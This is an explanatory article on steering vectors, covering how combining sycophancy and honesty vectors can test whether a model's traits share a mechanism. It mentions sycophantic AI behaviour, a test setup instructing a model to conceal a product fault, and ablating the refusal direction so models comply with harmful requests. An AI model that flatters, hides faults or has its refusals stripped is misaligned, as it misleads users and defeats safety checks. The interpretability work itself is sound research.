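# Combining steering vectors to test whether a model's traits are separate

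## What steering vectors are and what combining them can test

A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a running language model's internal activations to strengthen or weaken one behaviour. Adding a refusal vector makes a chat model decline harmless requests. Subtracting a sycophancy vector should make the model less likely to agree with a user who is wrong. The technique needs little data and doesn't change the model's weights. Most people who use it want better control over what a model writes.

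Steering vectors can also be used for measurement. People now routinely describe language models with psychological words such as "sycophantic" and "honest", and it is often unclear whether two such words refer to two things inside the model or one. Applying two vectors separately and then together gives evidence about this that neither vector gives alone.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

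A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the last token's final vector into a probability of coming next for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The numbers the model computes during a run are its activations.

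A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at every layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer consists of attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. Both read from the stream and add their output to it, so the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus the outputs of all earlier layers. Each output stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

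Steering uses this arrangement. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream halfway up, the later layers process it just as they would process the output of an earlier layer. Finding a vector for a behaviour relies on the observation that many features people can name correspond roughly to directions in activation space. For example, in older word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that some features are approximately linear directions, from a strong one, that nearly all are, and judges the strong one almost certainly false for transformers. Steering needs only the weak hypothesis, but the behaviour being steered must be among the features that are approximately linear.

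### Building a vector and applying it

The usual recipe is difference in means. Collect prompts or answers that show the behaviour, $D^{+}$, and others that do not, $D^{-}$. Record the residual stream $\mathbf{h}(x)$ for each example $x$ at a fixed layer and token position, average within each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{|D^{+}|}\sum_{x \in D^{+}} \mathbf{h}(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D^{-}|}\sum_{x \in D^{-}} \mathbf{h}(x)$$

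Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions. Two examples with the behaviour give activations (5, 7) and (7, 5), with mean (6, 6). Two examples without it give (2, 3) and (4, 1), with mean (3, 2). The steering vector is the difference between the means, (3, 4). Real streams have thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same. Averaging reduces random variation between examples and keeps any consistent difference between the two sets, including differences the experimenter did not intend.

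An early version of the method, in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), took the difference between a single pair of prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) used hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares five ways of turning activations into a direction, but difference in means was still the standard method in October 2026, according to *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026).

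To apply the vector, researchers add a multiple of it to the stream:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{r}$$

This operation is called activation addition, and the coefficient $\alpha$ is called the dose. In the toy example, an activation of (2, 1) becomes (5, 5) at a dose of 1 and (3.5, 3) at a dose of 0.5. A negative dose moves the activation in the opposite direction and should suppress the behaviour. The size of the change depends on the length of $\mathbf{r}$ as well as on $\alpha$, so equal doses of two vectors need not change the activation by the same amount.

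*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on a range of personas and traits. Expression of the trait peaked at moderate coefficients and then fell, while the coherence of the text dropped throughout. A vector that works on average can also fail on individual prompts. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* cites a 2024 finding that difference-in-means vectors shift behaviour in the wrong direction on 30 to 50% of inputs.

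Directional ablation is a different operation. It removes from each activation the part that lies along the steering direction, and leaves the rest alone. With $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ for the vector scaled to length 1:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\top}\mathbf{h}$$

In the toy model, the activations (2, 1) and (4, 7) score 2 and 8 along the steering direction. Addition at a dose of 1 raises both scores by the same amount, so the second is still 6 higher than the first. Ablation lowers the first score by 2 and the second by 8, so both end at zero. The size of the change from addition therefore doesn't depend on how much of the feature is already present, while ablation removes exactly the amount present and has no adjustable strength. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that zero along a direction isn't necessarily a sensible value for an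 activation, and ablation made one of the models in that study produce nonsense.

Adding a steering vector tests whether its direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablating that direction tests whether the behaviour depends on it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found evidence of both for refusal. They built difference-in-means vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in each of 13 open chat models. Adding the vector at one layer made the models refuse harmless requests, and ablating it at every layer and position made them comply with many harmful ones.

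Injecting a direction can produce a behaviour even when removing that direction has little effect. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, extracted directions for several modes of sycophancy. Injecting the directions for a flattering, approval-seeking mode into neutral runs reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift. Removing the same directions from sycophantic runs did almost nothing. For every mode, removal caused less than 7% of the disruption caused by wiping the whole layer, probably because the model also carries the same information elsewhere. A study that reports only injection or only removal has therefore tested half of what "this direction controls the behaviour" seems to mean.

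### Constructs and their labels

Sycophancy is a construct, a property that people infer from a model's behaviour to explain it and cannot observe directly. They might infer it when a model agrees that 18 − 12 = 5 because a user has said so, or calls a mediocre poem brilliant. The term "construct" comes from psychology, where researchers have long had to argue that a test score reflects the trait it is supposed to reflect. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) applies this argument to language models and lists the ways it can fail. One is that the model produces the right sort of answer through a different process from the one assumed in interpreting the score.

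Even the behavioural definition of sycophancy is unsettled. In *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and found the word applied to giving in on facts, echoing opinions, praising the user's abilities and soothing the user's feelings, among other things. One benchmark in their review ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested, and another ranks it as the least. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours count as sycophantic.

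A shared label shows that people found some outputs similar, but it isn't evidence that the same mechanism inside the model produces them. Separate labels aren't evidence of separate mechanisms either, since two words can easily describe the same one.

A single "sycophancy vector" can raise both flattery and false agreement even if the two have no common mechanism. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. If flattery and false agreement have entirely separate directions, but the examples used to build the vector contain some of each, the difference in means will be a blend of the two directions, and adding it will raise both behaviours.

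### Three claims of separateness

When researchers write that two traits are "separate" or "independent" inside a model, they may mean any of three things.

*The two directions differ.* Researchers can check this without steering anything by comparing the vectors, usually through the cosine of the angle between them. This is the easiest of the three claims to establish, but it doesn't show that the directions are independent throughout the model. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for a refusal direction at exact right angles to the difference-in-means one. They then ablated each direction in turn and measured how strongly the other showed up in the activations on 128 harmful instructions. In both cases, the other direction showed up less in the later layers. When two directions are at right angles, removing one leaves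 the other untouched at that point in the stream, but the next layers compute from the altered stream and can still change how strongly the other shows up.

*Each vector changes only its own behaviour.* This claim is about effects, so testing it requires an intervention. Researchers add vector A and measure the change in behaviour A (the self-effect) and behaviour B (the cross-effect), then do the same with vector B. Vennemeyer and colleagues did this for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and sycophantic praise. Averaged across layers in Qwen3-30B, the sycophantic-agreement vector changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by 16.6 percentage points and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0. This is good evidence of selectivity, and in this sense their description of the behaviours as "independently steerable" is accurate.

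Two vectors act independently when applied together if vector A has the same effect whether or not vector B is present. Vennemeyer and colleagues add one behaviour vector at a time, and in one check they also project out the other behaviours' directions. Their steering results therefore do not establish that the vectors act independently.

Two steering vectors can each affect only their own trait when applied alone, yet interact when applied together. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 10% of the time. Adding an agreement vector raises the rate to 40%, while adding a praise vector leaves it at 10%, so praise seems not to affect agreement. If the vectors acted independently, adding both would give a rate of 40%. But the rate could also be 15%, if a later layer responds to the agreement signal only when there is no praise signal, or 70%, if praise amplifies agreement that is already present.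 The single-vector results are equally consistent with all three outcomes.

Conversely, the effects of two vectors can combine independently even when one of the vectors is not selective. For example, if one vector raises agreement by 30 points, a second, unselective vector raises it by 10, and the pair raises it by 40, their effects combine independently on that scale.

The combined effect of two steering vectors on behaviour has to be measured directly, because it may not equal the sum of their separate effects. Two vectors added to the residual stream at the same layer sum exactly at that layer. But the attention and feed-forward steps after it are nonlinear, and so is the conversion of the final vector into probabilities.

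The smallest adequate experiment has four conditions: neither vector, A alone, B alone, and both. The prompts and each vector's layer and strength stay the same throughout. The experimenter measures both behaviours in every condition and checks whether adding A changes them as much with B as without it. The interaction contrast is the difference between those two effects. In the invented example, the agreement vector alone raises the rate by 30 points. If the rate with both vectors is 15%, adding the agreement vector to the praise vector raises it by only 5 points.

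### Combining vectors for control

Many researchers have applied several steering vectors at once, mostly to get a model that does several things together, such as being concise, being friendly and writing in French. This goal shapes what they report, because they treat interference between vectors as a defect to remove. A study testing whether two constructs are separate would instead report that interference as its result.

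In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on five behaviours: myopia, wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and anti-immigration views. Merging the five vectors into one mostly failed. Injecting them at five neighbouring layers worked better, at least for myopia and wealth-seeking. But all five vectors shared one steering strength, so they could not be varied separately, and four of the five were injected at a different layer from the single-vector baseline. The experiment also didn't test vectors in pairs. With this design, it can show that some of the effect on agreeableness and anti-immigration views was lost, but not which vector was responsible.

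Many later methods alter the vectors before combining them. *ORBIT* (2026) replaces addition with rotations, because longer vectors can dominate a sum and opposed ones can cancel. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tunes a layer and a steering strength for each trait separately, then compares four ways of combining the vectors. One removes from the second vector whatever it shares with the first. Another averages the two, which halves the strength of each. These methods are sensible if the aim is a usable model, but the joint run no longer contains the vectors from the single runs, and the adjustment may have removed any overlap between the traits.

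Some papers on control come close to this measurement. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) calls the earlier evidence on adding vectors mixed, says that no study had isolated the cause, and tests whether layers and steering strengths that work for one attribute still work when another is added. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) sorts all 171 pairs of 19 traits in one model into 64 constructive, 67 dominant (one trait prevails) and 40 destructive combinations. This shows much more about how traits relate than a success rate would. However, every pair was tested at the maximum steering coefficient. Strong steering can damage a model's output by itself, so a destructive result may mean that the two traits share internal mechanisms, or only that the steering was too strong.

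## What shared and separate constructs would each predict

Researchers can usually explain the result of steering with two vectors together after they have seen it. If an honesty vector weakens the effect of a sycophancy vector, the two words might name one mechanism, two mechanisms might compete, or one might block the other. So the first step is to write down the rival explanations, and what each predicts, before running the experiment.

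Sycophancy and honesty make a good test pair because their relation is unclear. Agreeing with a false claim to please the user seems dishonest by definition. But a model can also side with a user on a matter of taste without saying anything false, or conceal a fact for reasons other than pleasing the user.

The two behaviours need separate scores, because if one answer counts as both sycophantic and dishonest, the scores will move together whatever happens inside the model. Suppose an experimenter uses three sets of prompts. In the sycophancy prompts, the user prefers one of two equally good titles and asks which is better. $S$ is the share of answers that side with the user. In the honesty prompts, the model has instructions to conceal a product fault, and a user with no stated view asks about faults. $H$ is the share of answers that reveal the fault. In the contested prompts, the user states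 a false claim, which the model can endorse, correct or hedge about.

### Five accounts of sycophancy and honesty

In the simplest account, sycophancy and honesty both depend on a single internal quantity $m$, the model's readiness to tell people what they want to hear. Sycophancy is $S = f(m)$, which increases with $m$, and honesty is $H = g(m)$, which decreases with $m$. The sycophancy vector raises $m$ by $a$ and the honesty vector lowers it by $b$, so either vector alone moves the two behaviours in opposite directions. Applying both leaves the model at $m + a - b$, and if $a = b$ it behaves as if it had not been steered.

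If there are two independent mechanisms, $S$ depends on $m$ while $H$ depends on a different quantity, $n$. Each vector then changes only its own behaviour, so $S$ with both vectors equals $S$ with the sycophancy vector alone. This prediction holds whether $S$ is measured in percentage points or any other unit.

The two behaviours could also share an early stage and then diverge. Some early layers might detect that the candid answer will be unwelcome and pass that signal to two later processes, one that makes the model side with the user and another that makes it withhold information. A vector that acts on the shared stage would then change both behaviours, as if they had one mechanism, while a vector that acts after it would change only one. Each vector's effect on the other behaviour should therefore shrink as researchers build and inject the vectors at later layers.

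Separate mechanisms can still compete for one output, since a model gives only one answer at a time. On a contested prompt with just two possible answers, let $m$ be the strength of the push to endorse the claim and $n$ the push to correct it:

$$P(\text{endorse}) = \frac{e^{m}}{e^{m} + e^{n}}$$

Raising $m$ makes a correction less likely without changing $n$. The mechanisms don't interact on the other two sets of prompts, so no cross-effects should appear there.

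Finally, honesty might act as a gate on sycophancy. Then $H = g(n)$ as before, but $S = k(n)\,f(m)$, where $k$ falls towards zero as $n$ rises. Suppose the model sides with the user 10% of the time without steering and 40% of the time with the sycophancy vector. If the honesty vector halves $k$, the rates become 5% with the honesty vector alone and 20% with both, so the effect of the sycophancy vector drops from 30 points to 15. The sycophancy vector does not change honesty, because $H$ depends only on $n$.

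| Account | Self-effects | Cross-effects | Both vectors, matched in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, two names | Each vector raises its own behaviour | Each vector lowers the other behaviour | The effects cancel; both behaviours return to baseline |
| Two independent mechanisms | Each vector raises its own behaviour | None | Each behaviour changes as much as under its own vector alone |
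| Shared early stage, separate later ones | Each vector raises its own behaviour | Present at the shared stage, absent after it | Effects cancel at the shared stage; full separate effects after it |
| Competition for one output | Each vector raises its own behaviour | Only on contested prompts | On contested prompts, endorsing and correcting offset each other; elsewhere, full separate effects |
| Honesty gates sycophancy | The sycophancy vector works only as far as the gate is open | The honesty vector lowers sycophancy; the sycophancy vector leaves honesty alone | Honesty rises in full; sycophancy ends lower than under its own vector |

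The self-effects barely differ from row to row, so showing only that a sycophancy vector makes a model more sycophantic is not evidence for any of these accounts over the others.

### Double dissociation

Psychologists faced this problem earlier, in studies of brain damage. A patient who fails one task and passes another may have lost a component that only the failed task needs, or the failed task may just be harder. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which is no reason to think the brain has a separate system for each.

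In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber proposed looking for a second patient with the opposite pattern. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) traces the idea from Teuber's definition, in which one patient performs normally on task I and poorly on task II, while another, with damage in a different place, does the reverse. Later psychologists dropped the condition about place because they wanted to find components of the mind, not regions of the brain. Their best-known pair comes from memory research. Patient HM could repeat a string of digits normally but could not store new events. Patient KF, given two digits, could recall only the first, yet learned new material normally. In the leading model of the time, information could reach long-term memory only through short-term memory, so KF should not have been able to learn normally.

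A steering experiment uses two vectors in place of the two patients. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) cites Shallice for its design, which tests whether a vector built from one subtype of sycophancy also changes another. The result differed between the two models tested.

Shallice also showed that the test fails if it only compares each patient's scores across tasks. For example, two patients might have damage to the same system, one mild and one severe. The mild case scores 95 on task I and 70 on task II, and the severe case scores 20 and 40. Each patient does better on a different task, but only because performance on task I falls slowly at first and then sharply as damage increases, while performance on task II declines steadily. The mild case scores higher than the severe one on both tasks. Shallice's stricter pattern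 requires patient A to score higher than patient B on task I, and B to score higher than A on task II. For steering, this means comparing the two vectors' effects on the same behaviour, because it isn't enough to show that each vector moves one behaviour more than the other.

Even the stricter pattern can come from a single neural network. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, used a network that maps written words to their meanings and then to sounds. Patients had shown opposite deficits, with one reading 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, and another reading 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete words. Plaut's network had no separate parts for the two kinds of word, but concrete words had more features of meaning and so relied more on a set of connections that cleaned up the meaning. Cutting those connections mostly hurt the reading of concrete words,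 while cutting the connections that led in from the spelling mostly hurt the reading of abstract words.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, examined several such results and found that some came from networks that were too small. With 30 hidden units, losing a single connection could change an output drastically, so each unit behaved almost like a module. With 100 units, most of these large changes disappeared. But Bullinaria did get a crossover dissociation in a 100-unit network with no modules. He showed the network irregular items about 30 times as often as regular ones, then damaged it in two ways, by carefully chosen amounts. Juola and Plunkett, in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (2000), attribute apparent double dissociations in their single-mechanism network to chance, as the two tails of a bell curve. The same thing could easily happen in steering. A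 researcher who tries hundreds of combinations of layer and dose, then reports the most selective vector for each behaviour, is choosing results from both tails of the distribution.

The main reply is that double dissociation is evidence rather than proof. Davies argues that psychologists use it like any other evidence, to shift support towards whichever theory explains it best, and the findings about KF's memory did shift support. I find this mostly convincing for steering too, although it means that a double dissociation shows less. Plaut's two lesions damaged parts of the network that did different work, but the work wasn't divided into abstract words and concrete words. If a sycophancy vector and an honesty vector doubly dissociate, the model probably has at least two internal quantities on which the behaviours depend unequally, but neither quantity has to match what people mean by "sycophancy"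 or "honesty".

### Additive factors

Saul Sternberg's method, from *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), looks for separate parts within a single task. Suppose a person identifies a digit and then, once that is finished, prepares a response. The total time is the sum of the two stages. A degraded digit lengthens only identification and a complicated response lengthens only preparation, so the two delays should add:

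$$T(F, G) = A(F) + B(G)$$

Here $F$ is the quality of the digit and $G$ is the complexity of the response. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) reports an experiment of this kind in which the two factors changed reaction time by 34 and 25 milliseconds, with an interaction of 2 milliseconds (standard error 5). *Reading Aloud* gives the usual rule that additive effects suggest separate stages, while an interaction suggests that both factors affect at least one stage in common.

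Applying the rule requires knowing how the parts combine. The durations of successive stages add up to a total time, but an agreement rate has no such obvious components to sum. *Parallel effects of memory set activation and search on timing* treats the probability of a correct answer as the product of the probabilities of two successive steps. Factors that act on separate steps would then have additive effects on the logarithm of that probability, but would interact when their effects are measured in percentage points.

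Stafford and Gurney also argued that a single process can produce additive data. They used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may itself name a different colour. Sternberg (2013) replied in *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* that additivity supports separate stages but doesn't imply them, and that Stafford and Gurney's single-process simulation wasn't additive. Additivity requires the delay from a conflicting word to be the same at every level of colour saturation, but the simulation's delays at five levels were 1.77, 1.10, 1.00, 1.12 and 1.47 in its own units. Sternberg added that the other known alternatives to stages still produced additivity through distinct processes.

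*How to discover modules in mind and brain* (Henson, 2011) gives a simpler counterexample, the one most relevant to steering. A single module receives a weighted sum of two factors, $E = uF + vG$, and its output is proportional to $E$. The factors' effects are perfectly additive even though there is only one module. Two steering vectors that act on the same internal quantity come close to this case because researchers add them together. If sycophancy rises roughly linearly with that quantity, one mechanism will produce additive effects. Additivity in the sycophancy score alone is therefore no evidence against the one-mechanism account.

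Henson's solution is to measure two things. If $S$ and $H$ both depend on one quantity, and each only rises or only falls as it increases, then plotting $S$ against $H$ for every condition gives points on a single rising or falling curve. Psychologists call this state-trace analysis. The curve can have any shape that keeps rising or keeps falling, so the test doesn't depend on the scale of either score. For sycophancy and honesty, the curve should fall. If some condition raises both scores above baseline, no single quantity can explain it, because the rise in sycophancy requires $m$ to go up and the rise in honesty requires it to go down.

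This result rules out a single quantity but not a single network, so it is compatible with Bullinaria's simulation. It also doesn't show where the separation occurs. Henson notes that two regions can respond differently because they receive different input from earlier processing. A steering study that scores only the finished answers has the same problem, because the separation could arise in any layer before the answer.

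### Why a vector can move more than one construct

These predictions assume that the sycophancy vector affects only sycophancy, but a vector built from mixed examples, such as flattery and false agreement, blends their directions. A theorem by Nora Belrose, published by the research group EleutherAI, shows how general this problem is for difference-in-means vectors.

Suppose somebody has labelled a set of examples as sycophantic or not, perhaps badly. Let $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ be the difference in means between the two groups. Now consider any linear predictor of the labels, $\eta(\mathbf{x}) = \boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\mathbf{x} + c$, which scores an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by its position along $\boldsymbol{\beta}$. Belrose calls the predictor admissible if it does better than the best constant guess. For the usual loss functions, every admissible predictor satisfies

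$$\boldsymbol{\beta}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\delta} > 0$$

The proof is by contradiction. If the overlap were zero or negative, the sycophantic examples would score no higher on average than the others. Replacing every score with the overall average would then not increase the expected loss. That average is a constant guess, so the predictor would be no better than a constant guess.

Adding $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ to an activation therefore raises the score of every admissible predictor. Belrose also proves that, among directions of equal length, this one maximises the worst-case effect on a predictor that the researcher cannot identify. This guarantee is useful for control, because the vector will shift the concept the model uses in the intended direction even if the labels don't quite match that concept. But it is a problem when testing whether constructs are separate, because the vector will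 also shift any other construct that happens to predict the labels.

A toy model has one axis for sycophancy and an unrelated axis for dishonesty. Dishonest statements appear in 80 of 100 sycophantic examples and 20 of 100 non-sycophantic ones. If each trait counts as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the sycophancy vector, which is the difference between the two groups' averages, is (1, 0.6), so adding it also makes the model less honest. If dishonest statements were equally common in both groups, the vector would be (1, 0).

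The theorem guarantees the sign of the overlap but not its size, which may be tiny. It also concerns what a linear predictor can extract from the activations, information the model may not use when it generates an answer.

### Results that separate the accounts

A cross-effect alone therefore can't distinguish one mechanism from two independent mechanisms with mixed vectors, but applying both vectors together can. Suppose the honesty vector in the toy model is mixed in the same way and lowers dishonesty by 1 and sycophancy by 0.6. The two vectors then sum to (0.4, −0.4), which means more sycophancy and less dishonesty than at baseline. One mechanism cannot produce that combination, however mixed the vectors are.

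A cross-effect is evidence against independence only if it remains after researchers rebuild the vectors from examples balanced for the other trait. An interaction is better evidence against independence when there are no cross-effects, because then no change of scale can remove it.

The competition and single-mechanism accounts make identical predictions on contested prompts with two possible answers, because the probability of endorsing the claim depends only on $m - n$, which behaves as one quantity. Suppose the model endorses the claim 27% of the time without steering, 73% with the sycophancy vector and 5% with the honesty vector. With both vectors at matched strength, both accounts predict 27% again. The interaction is −24 percentage points, but zero on a log-odds scale.

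Hedged answers can help distinguish competition from a single mechanism. Suppose the model endorses, corrects and hedges equally often without steering, and each vector adds 2 to the exponent for its own answer. Under competition, the pair of vectors produces 47% endorsements, 47% corrections and only 6% hedges. Under a single mechanism, the vectors cancel and all three answers stay at a third. Cross-effects on the uncontested prompts would also be evidence against pure competition.

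The gate account fails if the sycophancy vector changes honesty, or if it works equally well with and without the honesty vector. A gate that lets through a fixed fraction is harder to distinguish from two successive steps whose probabilities multiply, because both give the same sycophancy rates in all four conditions. Testing for a shared early stage requires injecting the vectors at several depths, because early injection makes the traits look like one mechanism and late injection makes them look like two.

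Several of these tests depend on showing that there is no effect, and a non-significant result is not enough to show that. Sternberg gives the example of a 2.5-millisecond effect measured in six people. It looks negligible, but with a standard error of 5 milliseconds, it is compatible with a true effect of 15 milliseconds. A ceiling can also hide an effect. If the model already reveals the product fault 99% of the time, an honesty vector can barely raise that rate. Researchers should therefore choose prompts with moderate baseline rates and record, with their predictions, the largest cross-effect they would still count as no effect.

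## Building and checking each vector before combining

A flaw in either vector can be mistaken for evidence about the traits. If an honesty vector also makes answers longer, honesty may seem to interact with any behaviour that depends on length. Researchers therefore need to check each vector alone before combining the two, starting with the examples used to build it.

### Crossed contrast sets

Suppose a user is choosing between two second-hand bicycles, says the red one looks nicer, and asks a shop's chatbot about it. The red bicycle has worn brakes. The chatbot can agree with the user about the colour or stay neutral, and it can mention the brakes or leave them out, so there are four possible replies to the same prompt.

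| | Mentions the brakes | Leaves out the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Sides with the user on colour | Sycophantic and honest | Sycophantic and dishonest |
| Stays neutral on colour | Not sycophantic, honest | Not sycophantic, dishonest |

A researcher writes all four replies for a few hundred scenarios of this kind and averages the activations within each cell. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{sh}$ be the mean of a cell, where $s$ is 1 if the replies side with the user and $h$ is 1 if they mention the fault. Both vectors come from the same four means:

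$$\mathbf{v}_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{11} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{01}) + (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{10} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{00})\right] \qquad \mathbf{v}_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(\boldsymbol{\mu}_{11} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{10}) + (\boldsymbol{\mu}_{01} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{00})\right]$$

Half of the replies on each side of the sycophancy comparison are honest, so honesty cancels out of $\mathbf{v}_S$. In the earlier toy model, using a crossed set changes the mixed sycophancy vector from (1, 0.6) to (1, 0).

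Using only honest replies would also keep honesty out of the sycophancy vector and take half the writing, but the vector might then work only in honest replies. With all four cells, the researcher can compute the sycophancy difference separately for honest replies ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_{11} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{01}$) and dishonest ones ($\boldsymbol{\mu}_{10} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{00}$). If the two differences point in very different directions, their average may not describe either one.

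For some pairs of traits, it isn't possible to write examples of every combination because the definitions overlap. If sycophancy means endorsing a user's claim that the model has good reason to think false, no response can be both sycophantic and honest. Adding cases where the user is right would fill this gap, but the vector would then cover agreement in general, including agreement that isn't sycophantic. The practical solution is to use a kind of sycophancy that can be either honest or dishonest, such as siding with users on matters of taste, and to limit the conclusion to that kind.

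*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) has the largest collection of matched examples so far. The researchers built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from about two million short stories. For each pair, a language model wrote a shared setup and then two stories from it, one for each pole. Earlier work on emotions compared each emotion with the average of all the others. Most of the others were negative, so a "calm" vector built that way mainly separates pleasant from unpleasant. Its meaning also shifts whenever the list of emotions changes.

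Using the same setup for both vectors does not make the traits vary independently. Warm characters are usually empathetic too, and in Qwen3-8B the vectors for warmth and empathy have a cosine of 0.943. Across the whole collection, the largest shared component accounts for 23 to 25% of the total and runs roughly from good conduct to bad, with earning trust at one end and exploitation at the other. This component alone will make any two vectors overlap if each contrasts a virtue with a vice.

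Balancing also removes only the differences that someone thought to balance. In the English stories about admitting or hiding an error, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories on one side and none on the other. To test how much such words mattered, Scherbakov and colleagues rebuilt the vectors for ten pairs after replacing the 30 most distinctive words of each pole with neutral nouns like "thing" and "place". Eight of the ten rebuilt vectors had a cosine of at least 0.94 with the original, but one fell to 0.78. The same test is easy to run on any two vectors. Length has to be balanced separately. In the bicycle example, replies that mention the brakes will be longer unless the other replies include a harmless detail of the same length.

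### Stability and held-out tests

A vector can sort examples well even when its direction still depends heavily on which examples it was built from. The usual measure of sorting is AUROC, the chance that a random example with the trait scores higher along the vector than a random example without it. Scherbakov and colleagues tested three model families and found that with eight stories per pole, the median AUROC on new stories was between 0.81 and 0.93. But two vectors built from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories per pole, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93.

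Braun found that for most behaviours tested with multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, a vector built from about 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500. Tests of whether traits are separate depend on the vectors' directions, so they need the larger numbers of pairs.

Both vectors should also come from prompts in the same format. Braun compared seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or the answer itself. The formats gave clearly different directions for the same behaviour, although the vectors steered about equally well. Scherbakov and colleagues found much closer agreement between formats, with average cosines of about 0.9 or higher, but they changed only the text around an identical story. The traits whose vectors changed most between formats concerned how a response is presented, such as verbosity and calibrated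 certainty. Honesty and sycophancy vectors may well include some of these presentation traits.

Held-out prompts test whether the vector has captured more than the quirks of the examples used to build it. Leaving out a whole group is a stronger test than a random split, because both parts of a random split share the same quirks. Scherbakov and colleagues built vectors without one language, one genre or one of the two models that wrote the stories, then used them to classify the stories in the missing group. The median AUROC was at least 0.993 in every case.

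A vector that can sort text may still fail to steer what the model writes. The evidence seems to conflict on whether any property of the activations shows in advance which vectors will steer. Braun found that vectors steered more reliably when the positive and negative examples were better separated along them. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, whose experiments also appear in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, found no relation across 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The results probably differ because Braun divided the distance between the two groups by their spread, while Bas and Novak used the raw difference, which can be large even when the groups overlap. Bas and Novak also scored free text from a much wider range of behaviours, including impressions of public figures, which steered badly.

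Neither measure replaces steering with the vector and checking the result. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) sets a sensible standard. A vector passed if steering with it significantly changed the behaviour's own score in the intended direction in at least one of six kinds of prompt, and didn't significantly change it in the wrong direction in any of them. Of 67 behaviours, 52 passed in each of two Gemma models and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. A vector that fails can't be used in a combination experiment, because if it does nothing, its lack of effect on another trait is no evidence that the two traits are separate.

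### Layer, dose and random controls

Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, and Scherbakov and colleagues offer a partial explanation. In Qwen3-8B, the output of the feed-forward networks in blocks 9 to 18 opposes the direction that a concept vector has at the end of the model, and from block 19 it follows that direction. A vector added too early is therefore partly cancelled, while one added too late has few layers left to act on. Concepts came through most strongly when vectors were injected at layer 19. In the other two models, the best layer was also within one block of where the output switched direction.

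Both vectors should normally be added at the same layer, unless the experiment is testing the effect of depth. Ong and colleagues used a single layer for all the vectors in each of three models: layer 16 of 34, layer 22 of 48 and layer 13 of 28. Researchers should choose the layer based on self-effects, meaning how each vector changes its own trait, and should measure these on prompts that they then leave out of the combination experiment. Choosing the layer with the smallest cross-effects would bias the experiment toward finding that the traits are separate.

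The dose needs an upper limit, because incoherent text gets odd scores on every measure. Ong and colleagues measured dose as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream. For each vector, they found the widest range of doses in which every sampled answer was at most 20% more surprising to the unsteered model than normal text and was not too repetitive. The limits were between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen2.5-7B, so a safe dose in one model is a poor guide to a safe dose in another.

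The limit can also depend on the sign of the dose and on the number of examples used to build the vector. At a dose of 0.5 in Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found heavy repetition in 17% of answers steered towards the named concept and 47% of those steered towards its opposite. Bas and Novak found that a vector for a vegan persona worked at higher doses when they built it from more examples, so two vectors built from different numbers of examples may break down at different doses.

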